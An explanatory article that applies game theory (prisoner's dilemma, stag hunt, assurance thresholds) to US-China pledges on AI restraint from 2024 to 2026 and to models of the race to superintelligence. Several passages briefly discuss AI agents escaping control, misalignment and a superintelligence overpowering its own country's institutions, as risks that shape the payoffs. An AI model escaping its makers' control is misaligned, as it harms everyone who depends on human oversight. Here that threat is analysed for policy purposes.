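# Self-enforcing agreements between the United States and China on AI restraint

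## What is a self-enforcing agreement, and what have the two governments agreed about AI?

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2024 their leaders have made each other several promises about it. Nobody can compel either government to keep them. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that accept its jurisdiction, and either country can veto any United Nations Security Council action to enforce a judgment. A promise between the two governments therefore lasts only while both believe that keeping it is in their interest.

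A *self-enforcing agreement* is one that each party keeps out of self-interest, without an outside enforcer. For example, drivers in the United States and China keep to the right even with no police in sight, because a driver who switched sides alone would soon crash. A promise between rival governments to stop spying on each other is unlikely to be self-enforcing, because each would gain by secretly continuing. Promises of that kind usually require *verification*, meaning agreed ways for one side to check the other's compliance, beyond what its own intelligence services see. For example, inspectors may count missiles at a base.

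### The payoffs of a pledge

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, is a way to work out which promises hold without outside enforcement. Suppose the United States and China each promise not to send AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) into the other's electricity grid to look for software flaws. Each government can comply or *defect*, which means break the pledge, openly or in secret. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese.

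| | China complies | China defects |
|---|---|---|
| **United States complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

These four payoffs are traditionally called reward (R), temptation (T), the sucker's payoff (S) and punishment (P). If both sides comply, each gets R = 3, because both grids stay safe. If only one defects, it gets T = 4, because it holds a list of its rival's weak points while its own grid remains unexplored, and the side that complied gets S = 0. If both defect, each gets P = 1.

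An *equilibrium* is a pair of choices in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. If both governments comply with the pledge, the United States can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by breaking it, and so can China. Mutual compliance is therefore not an equilibrium, and the pledge does not enforce itself. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, because a government that stopped searching while the other continued would drop from 1 to 0. Both sides would end up with 1 when they could have had 3, and signing the pledge would not by itself change these payoffs.

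Suppose instead that agents loose in a grid often cause blackouts by accident, and that the victim would take a blackout for an attack. The lone defector's payoff T might then fall from 4 to 2. A government that broke the pledge while the other kept it would go from 3 to 2, so neither would want to break it as long as it expects the other to comply. The pledge now enforces itself, although nobody has rewritten it or appointed an inspector. The numbers are made up, and only their order matters for this check. But the example shows why a promise's wording is a poor guide to its strength, which depends on what each government believes it would gain or lose by breaking it.

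### The pledges, 2024 to 2026

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, mainly its military uses. According to MacCarthy and Schonander's Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the conversation drifted to politics and trade.

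Six months later, at a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each government already thought this restraint wise, and that the diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. On their reading, it was not a formal agreement, because neither government made its restraint depend on the other's.

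That sentence does not define human control, and people could argue over whether a general with two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation exercises any. It also covers only the decision to use the weapons and does not mention the early-warning and targeting systems that would inform that decision. Whether the pledge holds depends on what either military could gain by automating the launch.

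President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in mid-May 2026. In April, the American AI company Anthropic had announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software, and that it would not release the model to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander call this announcement the turning point that brought the two governments back to talks. Anthropic included no Chinese institution in its programme for securing software against attacks that exploit such flaws, and it turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access.

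After the summit, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices, to keep AI models out of the hands of non-state actors. On 19 May, Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, a vaguer commitment than the protocol Bessent described.

Two months later, the membership and purpose of the talks were still undecided, and American analysts disagreed about both. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. The industry analyst Paul Triolo thought the talks could set up a crisis mechanism, with red lines on activities such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington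 think tank, proposed "parallel" action, in which each government tells the other what it has learned about testing and safeguards, and neither adopts a measure only because the other does. MacCarthy and Schonander agree with Sheehan.

Parallel action is almost automatically self-enforcing, because each side does only what it would have done alone, so it cannot produce a restraint that one side would accept only in exchange for the other's. Mutual limits of the kind McGuire had in mind could produce one, but a government that accepts a limit in exchange for another's will want to know whether the other side is complying.

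The plans became more specific in September. On Sunday 20 September, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency line for AI safety incidents, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* in the Hong Kong business paper 信報財經新聞. Bessent hoped the protocols, which were not yet ready, would give the two sides a common view of the main risks, including AI agents that escape control and non-state groups that use AI in cyberattacks. Four days later, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during the trade consultations just before the summit, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended a standing exchange among technical specialists, and a round of tariff talks is an odd setting for one.

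Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House announced the results late on the final evening in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the fact sheet's AI passage alongside the one from China's State Council, and the two nearly match. Both governments announced a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The United States expected the next exchange "by" November 2026, while China expected it "in" November.

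The American text also uses "Super Intelligence (SI)" where the Chinese text uses "AI". The White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese state news agency, Xinhua, kept "AI" in its bulletin (*Urgent*, 2026). The difference is probably one of vocabulary, since Trump dislikes the word AI. It would matter more if the two governments ever had to decide whether a fault in an ordinary model counted as an incident.

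The two governments had settled little else about the channel. Berkowitz noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would call for a message, or what each side would have to tell the other. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, described the Chinese Foreign Ministry's statement as a single page with few details. The statement also included a plan for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communications. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

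In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent set out what Washington expected from the next round of talks. The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models and discuss how to keep human judgment "firmly in command". China's public summary of the dialogue listed neither topic, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By 17 November the two governments had still not said who would staff the incident channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what the recipient of an alert should do. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one government could mistake the other's technical failure for an attack.

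Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. A day later Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had reached a more definite agreement, that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that competition between the two countries would not affect the understanding.

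Bessent's phrase "any military decisions" would cover a drone's choice of target or an air-defence battery's choice to fire, while his other phrase, "major military actions", would exclude most such cases. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe a commander who picks the target or an operator who watches a screen.

In the Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Xi urges the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account contains no agreement on military decisions. Beijing may well accept the understanding, because it is close to what Xi said, but the specific military version comes from one American official in a television interview.

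It is also unclear whether the dialogue has met since September. EconoTimes reported that, as of mid-November, the governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange they had promised for that month. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview mentions a session, though officials may have held one alongside the summit. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

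None of these pledges provides for verification. No inspector visits a command post or a data centre, and neither government has agreed to show the other its logs or test results. The incident channel comes closest to verification, but it would carry only what the sender chose to send. Neither government has promised to slow AI development, though others have proposed that they should.

### Three tests for a pledge

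Without inspectors, the strength of a pledge depends on the payoffs, and three tests help estimate them. *Gain from cheating* is T minus R, or how much better off a government would be if it broke the pledge while the other kept it. For instance, a government that kept quiet about a serious AI accident would avoid embarrassment and hide a weakness from its rival. In the grid example, the gain was 1 at first and −1 once the payoffs included the blackouts.

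*Visibility of a breach* is how soon the other side would notice it. A country that cheats collects T only until its rival finds out and responds, so early discovery shrinks the gain. If a country promised to keep some type of model off the market and one of its companies released it, the rival would know the same day, but a military that changed the software behind its launch procedures might conceal the change for years.

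A government has an *interest in restraint* when it does better by complying whatever the other side does, which requires that R exceed T and that S exceed P. Even after the blackouts, the grid pledge meets only the first requirement. A government that expected its rival to search its grid would still do better to search back, for a payoff of 1 instead of 0. If its own agents were so accident-prone that searching back left it worse off than not searching, it would keep the pledge even if it knew its rival was cheating.

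A pledge of the last kind needs no inspector, because a government that broke it would only hurt itself. MacCarthy and Schonander in effect place the 2024 nuclear statement in this category. Where one or both governments lack an interest in restraint, the need for verification depends on both how much a government could gain by cheating and how soon the other would notice. A modest gain may not tempt either government if the other would discover the breach within days, but a breach that could bring a large gain and stay hidden for years calls for verification.

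## How can one tell a coordination problem from a prisoner's dilemma?

One can sort most pledges by asking each government separately what it would do if it were sure that the other side would comply, and what it would do if it were sure that the other side would defect. In the first case it chooses between R and T, and in the second between S and P. The table below names the game for each pair of answers, assuming that both governments answer alike.

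| If sure the other complies | If sure the other defects | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Comply | Harmony |
| Comply | Defect | Stag hunt |
| Defect | Defect | Prisoner's dilemma (or deadlock) |
| Defect | Comply | Chicken |

Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The pledge not to search each other's electricity grids could be any of the other three games, depending on how much the AI agents find and how much damage they do by accident.

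### One pledge, three games

Suppose the agents find few flaws and cause frequent blackouts, so both governments have an interest in restraint. The payoffs might then be R = 4, S = 3, T = 2 and P = 1.

| Harmony | China complies | China defects |
|---|---|---|
| **United States complies** | 4, 4 | 3, 2 |
| **United States defects** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

If Beijing complies, Washington gets 4 by complying and 2 by searching. If Beijing searches, Washington gets 3 by complying and 1 by searching. Washington therefore complies whatever it expects Beijing to do, and Beijing likewise complies whatever it expects of Washington.

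Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984), a study of how states manage the world economy without a dominant power, distinguishes cooperation from harmony. In harmony, each side's policies automatically help the other reach its goals, even though neither takes the other into account. Cooperation begins when policies conflict and governments adjust them. If MacCarthy and Schonander are right that each government already thought the 2024 nuclear restraint wise, the governments' statement announced harmony rather than cooperation.

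Keohane considered harmony rare in world politics. Even free trade between friendly countries tends to cause disputes, because governments protect the industries that would lose from it, although every country would gain overall. The grid pledge could run into the same problem, because an intelligence agency might gain budget and prestige from searching a foreign grid even though its country would lose overall. It therefore matters whether the payoffs used in the analysis are the agency's or the country's.

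Now suppose the agents cause fewer accidents and bring back something useful, and let R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 1. The game is then a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | China complies | China defects |
|---|---|---|
| **United States complies** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **United States defects** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If a government is sure the other will comply, it complies too, because its payoff is then 4 rather than 3. If it is sure the other will defect, it also defects, for a payoff of 2 rather than 1. Mutual compliance and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria, and the governments could get stuck in mutual defection even though both prefer mutual compliance.

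Finally, suppose the agents cause no accidents and return with a detailed map of the rival's weak points. The pledge is then a prisoner's dilemma, as in the first version of the example. T is now 5 instead of 4, while R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 as before.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China complies | China defects |
|---|---|---|
| **United States complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **United States defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

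Each government searches regardless of what it expects the other to do, and reassurance that the other will comply strengthens its incentive to search. Washington gains 1 by searching if it is sure that Beijing will defect, and 2 if it is sure that Beijing will comply.

The two questions do not distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from *deadlock*, in which each side also defects whatever the other does but prefers mutual defection to mutual restraint. Distinguishing them requires comparing R with P. A government that thought its own hackers were much better than its rival's might prefer both sides searching to neither searching. It would then have no reason to want the pledge, even with inspectors.

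### How sure is sure enough?

Governments are rarely certain what the other will do, so in a stag hunt the choice depends on probabilities. Let p be the probability that the other side complies. A government that complies can expect pR + (1 − p)S on average, and one that defects can expect pT + (1 − p)P. Complying is at least as good when

p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S),

and solving for p gives the *assurance threshold*:

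p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

A government loses R − T by defecting against a side that complies, and P − S by complying against a side that defects. For the stag hunt above, the threshold is (2 − 1) / ((4 − 3) + (2 − 1)) = 0.5, so each government should comply if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to comply. The formula holds only for a stag hunt, where both differences are positive. A government complies in harmony and defects in a prisoner's dilemma, however likely the other is to comply.

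The order of the payoffs determines the equilibria, but the threshold also depends on their size. Suppose S, the payoff to a government that complies alone, is −7 instead of 1 because its rival could black out its cities in a war. The order is the same, so the game is still a stag hunt, but the threshold rises to 9 / (1 + 9) = 0.9. A government that feared coming second in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might put S even lower.

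A stag hunt can therefore fail even if both governments want restraint. Suppose that American officials see one chance in five that Chinese leaders regard the grid pledge as a prisoner's dilemma and will search regardless. Even if they were certain that China would otherwise comply, p could not exceed 0.8. That is enough to justify American restraint if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.9. At the higher threshold, Chinese leaders who guessed that the Americans had these doubts would expect an American search and order their own, even if they preferred mutual restraint. The pledge would then fail because the governments lacked information about each other.

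Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, was more hopeful about this game, which he called the assurance game. He expected two states that knew each other's preferences to settle on the outcome both liked best without a formal arrangement. But in *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990), which reprints the article with slight changes, he pointed out that states reach the worse equilibrium if each guards against its own worst outcome. His example is extradition. Some states hand over fugitives on an informal assurance that the other will do the same, while others insist on a treaty, only so that they can predict what the other will do.

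### Agreeing on a standard

Some coordination problems involve no restraint. Suppose the United States and China want to use the same severity scale for alerts on their new incident channel, but each prefers the scale its own officials already know.

| Choice of scale | China uses the American scale | China uses the Chinese scale |
|---|---|---|
| **United States uses the American scale** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
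| **United States uses the Chinese scale** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Either shared scale is an equilibrium. The governments may argue for months over which to adopt, but once they have chosen, neither gains by secretly switching, because the other would misread its alerts. Stein calls this a dilemma of common aversions because both sides want to avoid the same outcome. His real-world examples include the common railway gauge across Western Europe and the use of English in air traffic control.

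Stein uses cars at a crossing to illustrate two kinds of rule that can settle the argument. A rule can favour the same party every time, as if Cadillacs always went before Volkswagens, or it can depend on the situation, as when the car on the right goes first. For the incident channel, a rule of the second kind might require each alert to use the scale of the country where the incident began, so that neither government would have to concede that the other's scale was better.

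A coordination problem can turn into a different kind of game. Under the old practice for shortwave radio, a country could broadcast on any free frequency once it had registered its claim. As more states became independent and the band filled up, some newcomers found no room. According to Stein, they came to prefer broadcasting on an occupied frequency and causing a jam, in the hope that the other station would give up, to staying off the air. Earlier users had faced a coordination problem, but the newcomers faced something closer to a prisoner's dilemma, so they demanded planned allocation.

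### What each game requires of an agreement

Stein argued that the two problems call for different kinds of agreement. *Coordination* needs only a convention, so that each side knows what to expect. A party that departs from the convention does so openly, usually to press for a different rule, because it would gain nothing by cheating in secret. *Collaboration*, Stein's term for solving a prisoner's dilemma, requires an agreement that defines cheating, makes it observable and provides for monitoring. Stein cited the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons, as an example of collaboration.

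Stein also used "self-enforcing" only for agreements where a violation immediately hurts the side that commits it, without any response from the other side, as when a driver steers into oncoming traffic. The economist Lester Telser used the term more broadly, to include agreements that each side keeps because it fears a later response. By his definition, an agreement can sometimes enforce itself even in a prisoner's dilemma, if the two sides expect to deal with each other repeatedly.

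Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, criticized political scientists for treating the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of cooperation. He compared it with the coordination game, varying the number of players, options and repetitions, and the distribution of power among the players. He found that the two games differ in how much institutional structure an agreement needs, how stable it is and how easily states can adapt it.

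Adding countries can make a coordination agreement more stable but make cheating harder to trace in a prisoner's dilemma. If ten more countries adopted the severity scale, each would have more reason to keep using it, although replacing it with a better one would become harder. Suppose instead that a ban on grid searches was a prisoner's dilemma and ten more countries joined it. Each country would then have more rivals to watch, and more suspects if it found strange software in its grid. With only two parties, the United States and China would at least know whom to suspect first, although a third country could still pose as one of them.

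### Turning a dilemma into a coordination problem

Governments can also change which game they are playing. Barrett (2016) observed in *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation* that many environmental treaties only urge states to act in the common interest. Some get their members to punish free riders, and a few coordinate what states do. Barrett's best-known case is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans, and replacing them cost money. Every country gained from a healthier ozone layer whether or not it had helped, so each had a reason to leave the expense to others.

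The protocol bars its members from trading in these chemicals, and in certain products that contain them, with non-members. Suppose that two countries face the prisoner's dilemma above, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and that the ban lowers each country's payoff by 3 when only one of them joins. T falls to 2 and S to −3, while R and P don't change. A country that expects the other to join now gets 3 by joining and 2 by staying out, so it joins too. The dilemma has become a stag hunt, but a demanding one, because each country does better by joining only if it puts the chance that the other will join above 4 / (1 + 4) = 0.8.

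With many countries, and trade losses in proportion to the number on the other side of the ban, the same 0.8 is a tipping point, where joining benefits a country once four in five of the others have joined. The negotiators made that point easier to reach. The protocol took effect only after eleven countries that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so the first to sign did not risk cutting themselves off from everyone else. Developing countries received later deadlines, but their commitments were as binding and measurable as those of rich countries, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace*. Each new member also left the countries outside with fewer trading partners. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and *Earth stewardship*, a paper on environmental policy and social norms, attributes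 the treaty's success partly to the threat of trade restrictions.

Trade threats do not always work this well. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, found that tying trade to a shared good such as a stable climate produces a coordination game at best. With other payoffs, it produces a game of chicken or leaves the prisoner's dilemma in place. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett warned that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. In the example above, a country that joined alone would get −3 if it imposed the ban and 0 if it quietly let trade continue, so a country outside might not believe the threat. Border officials can at least stop a shipment of refrigerators, but a hidden search of a foreign grid would trigger no penalty until somebody found it.

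A treaty can also raise R for the side with the most to gain from cheating. In 1911 the United States, Britain, Japan and Russia banned hunting fur seals in the open sea, which was wiping out the herds. Countries that owned the breeding islands gave a share of their sealskins to those that gave up hunting at sea. Barrett's slides, *International Environmental Cooperation in the 21st Century*, list this sharing among five steps that "changed the rules of the game", along with measures to enforce compliance and keep new hunters out.

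A common danger can sometimes turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem without a treaty's penalties. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2012), Barrett considered countries whose combined emissions would cause a catastrophe above some level. If they all know that level, and avoiding the catastrophe is worth far more than it costs, a treaty can coordinate them to stay just below it. No country then wants to cheat, because its own extra emissions would trigger a catastrophe that harms it too. If nobody knows the level, a little cheating adds only a little risk, and coordination usually collapses.

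### When leaders see different games

All these payoffs are leaders' beliefs, and the two governments may not share them. Suppose Washington sees the grid pledge as a stag hunt, with the payoffs given earlier, while Beijing, which trusts its agents not to cause blackouts, sees a prisoner's dilemma. Beijing will search whatever Washington does. If Washington knows this, it will search too, and Washington will get 2 and Beijing 1, when they could have had 4 and 3. If Washington doesn't know, it will comply and get 1, while Beijing gets 5.

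This is a good reason to put the two questions to each government separately, and it also affects what an agreement should contain. Stein noted that when only one side would defect whatever the other did, only that side has to give up its freedom of choice, while the other needs assurance that it has done so. In this example, inspections in China would be more useful than inspections in the United States, but Beijing would be unlikely to accept such a lopsided arrangement without getting something in return.

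Stein argued that misjudging a rival does not change a government's choice if it would act the same way whatever the rival did. His example was the crisis between the United States and Japan in 1940 and 1941, which other scholars had already classed as deadlock. Either government might have been surprised to find itself at war, but neither would have given way had it read the other correctly. By the same reasoning, a pledge that rests on harmony survives almost any amount of suspicion, but suspicion can undo a pledge in a stag hunt because each government's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

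Leaders may care about their lead over the rival as well as their own results, as Trump seemed to when he gave American leadership as his reason for avoiding new guardrails. Stein showed that states which care only about the gap between them have no common interest. Even a weaker concern with the gap can undermine cooperation in a stag hunt. Suppose that each government subtracts from its own payoff a fraction w of its rival's. Mutual compliance is then worth 4 − 4w, and defecting alone is worth 3 − w. Once w exceeds one third, a government prefers to defect even if it is sure that the other will comply, so the pledge no longer enforces itself. In the harmony matrix, a government that is sure of its rival's compliance prefers to comply however large w is, because defecting alone would leave it behind its rival.

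A government's own account is weak evidence of which game it thinks it is playing. In both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma above, a government that planned to search would still be better off if the other complied, so it has good reason to promise restraint. Its behavior before anyone proposed a pledge is probably better evidence, especially if it gave something up by showing restraint then.

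## Is the race to superintelligence a prisoner's dilemma?

The race to superintelligence is a prisoner's dilemma if the leaders of the United States and China are confident enough that they would keep control of what they built. Critics of a mutual pledge not to build superintelligence usually describe the race this way. But if leaders think the risk of losing control exceeds some threshold, the race is a stag hunt, and the pledge could be self-enforcing if each side trusted the other enough. That threshold could be 1% or 50%, depending on how they weigh a catastrophe against a victory.

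### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of the race. Several teams compete to build the first AI. They expect it to transform the world, so each will skimp on safety if that helps it finish first. Disaster is more likely when there are more teams or more hostility between them, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger also rises when teams know more about each other. A team that knows it is slightly behind can see how little safety it would have to give up to get ahead.

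The teams in the model choose how careful to be, not whether to build superintelligence, so it is not quite a prisoner's dilemma. But the incentives are similar, because each team gains by taking less care and all of them end up in more danger.

Two papers from RAND, an American research organization, apply game theory to competing countries. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that want artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates by spending less on reducing risks. One country is certain to win the race, and it gets A while the other gets B. If either accelerates, both also lose c because of the added risk of catastrophe. At equal speeds, each has a 50% chance of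 finishing first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x.

Abraham and colleagues left the numbers open, so suppose that A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.25 and c = 1.

| | China keeps to baseline | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **United States keeps to baseline** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **United States accelerates** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Washington gains 1 by accelerating if Beijing does not, and 2 if Beijing does. Now let c rise to 3. Mutual restraint is still worth 6, but accelerating alone is worth only 5, so a country that trusts the other will hold back. If both accelerate, each gets 3, while a country that holds back alone gets 1. The game has become a stag hunt. In general, Abraham and colleagues found a prisoner's dilemma when

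(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and a coordination game when c is the larger. The left side is what a country gains by accelerating, which is the improvement in its chance of finishing first times the advantage of being first. In the stag hunt, the assurance threshold works out as this gain divided by c. With c = 3 it is 2/3, so a country should hold back if it thinks the other is at least 67% likely to do the same.

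A large prize is therefore not enough to make the race a prisoner's dilemma. If accelerating hardly changed who finished first, so that x was 0.45, the gain would be only 0.4, and the game would be a stag hunt even with c = 1.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, began with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Their economies grow fastest if they cooperate, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then added "wonder weapons" that might come with an AGI breakthrough, repeated rounds of play and the option of a preemptive strike, and each addition made the competition worse. Cooperation against the spread of AGI became possible once Root let other risks accumulate, including misuse and *misalignment*, which is an AI's pursuit of goals its makers did not intend. In both RAND papers, the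 two countries can escape the dilemma because they share a danger.

### How much risk changes the game?

In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Papenhausen (2026) worked out how large that danger has to be. In the model, if neither government builds superintelligence, nothing changes and both get 0. If only one builds, it is certain to win, and if both build, each is equally likely to win. The winner loses control of its AI with probability q, which costs both sides D. If it keeps control, it gains W and the other side loses W.

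The table gives the payoffs to one government, first in general and then for W = 1 and D = 9, which makes a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good.

| Outcome | Payoff | q = 0.05 | q = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds (R) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone (T) | (1 − q)W − qD | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Only its rival builds (S) | −(1 − q)W − qD | −1.40 | −2.60 |
| Both build (P) | −qD | −0.45 | −1.80 |

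If the risk is 5%, a government does better by building no matter what its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the risk is 20%, the game is a stag hunt, because a government does better by matching its rival. A government that trusts its rival to hold back prefers to do the same, since its payoff is 0 if neither builds and −1 if it builds alone. It would still build if it expected its rival to, because its payoff would be −1.8 instead of −2.6.

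The game changes where building alone is worth exactly as much as mutual restraint. Setting (1 − q)W − qD equal to 0 gives

q = W / (W + D),

which is 0.10 for W = 1 and D = 9. Papenhausen thinks a catastrophe could plausibly be 99 times as bad as winning is good, which would put the switch at 1%. Hunter Ash, whom Papenhausen was answering, had written that restraint makes no sense unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". That is roughly right for somebody who thinks a catastrophe only as bad as victory is good, but few people would put the end of humanity on that level.

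The builders of the first atomic bomb faced a similar question. Some feared that a test might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, but they calculated that the chance was small. Papenhausen points out that if the chance had been high enough, an agreement not to build the bomb would also have been a stag hunt.

What a government would lose by coming second does not affect the switch point. At that point it is deciding whether to build while its rival holds back, and it cannot lose a race that its rival is not running. So fear of defeat cannot turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. It does affect how much trust the stag hunt requires. With Papenhausen's payoffs, the assurance threshold is

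(1 − q)W / (qD).

For W = 1 and D = 9, a government that puts the risk at 12% should hold back only if it is at least 81% confident that its rival will. If it puts the risk at 20%, the required confidence drops to 44%. Just above the switch point, the pledge is technically self-enforcing, but it requires more trust than Washington and Beijing are likely to have in each other.

### Reasons to fear winning

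Papenhausen credited others with making the point earlier, including Grace (2026), who argued in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish actor. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reached a similar conclusion from assumptions that advocates of racing already make, including that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons.

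If that is true, a rival that saw the project coming would have reason to attack the data centres and chip factories behind it. An AI that could defeat a rival's armed forces could also defeat those of its own country if it escaped control. If it stayed under control, the few people who gave it orders could use it to overpower their own country's courts, legislature and voters. All three dangers lower T, the payoff for building alone, and Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a *trust dilemma*, another name for the stag hunt.

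Katzke and Futerman use payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint and 1 for a race as an illustration. Their text implies that a side that builds alone gets 2 and a side that holds back alone gets 0, but their table, read in the usual order, reverses these two payoffs. With the text's payoffs, the assurance threshold is 1 / (8 + 1), or 11%. They argue that verification could be far from perfect and still suffice, because the confidence a government needs falls as the gap between mutual restraint and a race widens.

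That is true if the gap widens because a catastrophe becomes more likely, but not if it widens because losing becomes worse. If losing is valued at −5 instead of −1 in Papenhausen's model, with the risk of catastrophe at 20%, a race is worth −3.4 instead of −1.8. The gap nearly doubles, but the required confidence rises from 44% to 71% because a government that holds back alone now has much more to lose.

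Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows how strong this effect can be. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, and would hold back only if it thought China was at least 90% likely to hold back too.

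The danger to a country's own institutions is probably the weakest of the three deterrents, because the harm would fall mainly on citizens, while the leader who decides whether to race might gain power.

### When one side is ahead

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allowed for a leader and a laggard. Their model has four variables:

- how far ahead the leader is
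- how much more the winner gets than the loser
- how uncertain it is whether and how anyone can build superintelligence
- how much a loss of control would cost, compared with the value of a safe win

Each side either races or pauses. Pausing slows a side down but makes its AI safe. A side that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe for everyone.

The 15% is a judgment by Roussel and colleagues, who chose a number between the low and high estimates in surveys. Researchers' median estimates of the risk of human extinction are often around 5%. But in a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on that scale, and respondents to an earlier survey gave a 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome.

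The formulas from Roussel and colleagues produce four cases, three of which can arise when two equally strong sides compete in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty. If the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, both sides race, which they call Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the game is a stag hunt, which they call Trust. Above 8.9 times, each side pauses whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then does less to secure a win.

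In the remaining case, Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both sides made the same choice, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. If only the leader pauses, its chance of winning falls to 67%, but it still pauses because if it raced, its likely victory would carry a 15% risk of disaster. Racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10% to 33%, which is enough for it to accept that risk. It would pause only if a catastrophe were at least 3.7 times as bad as a safe win is good. A pledge between two such countries would not be self-enforcing, and verification would matter most in the country that was behind.

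In this model, a side that pauses can still win, and someone always wins. The model therefore describes *pacing* (deliberately slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up) better than a ban. Restraint also looks less disadvantageous here than in Papenhausen's model, where a government that holds back alone is certain to lose.

### Changing the assumptions

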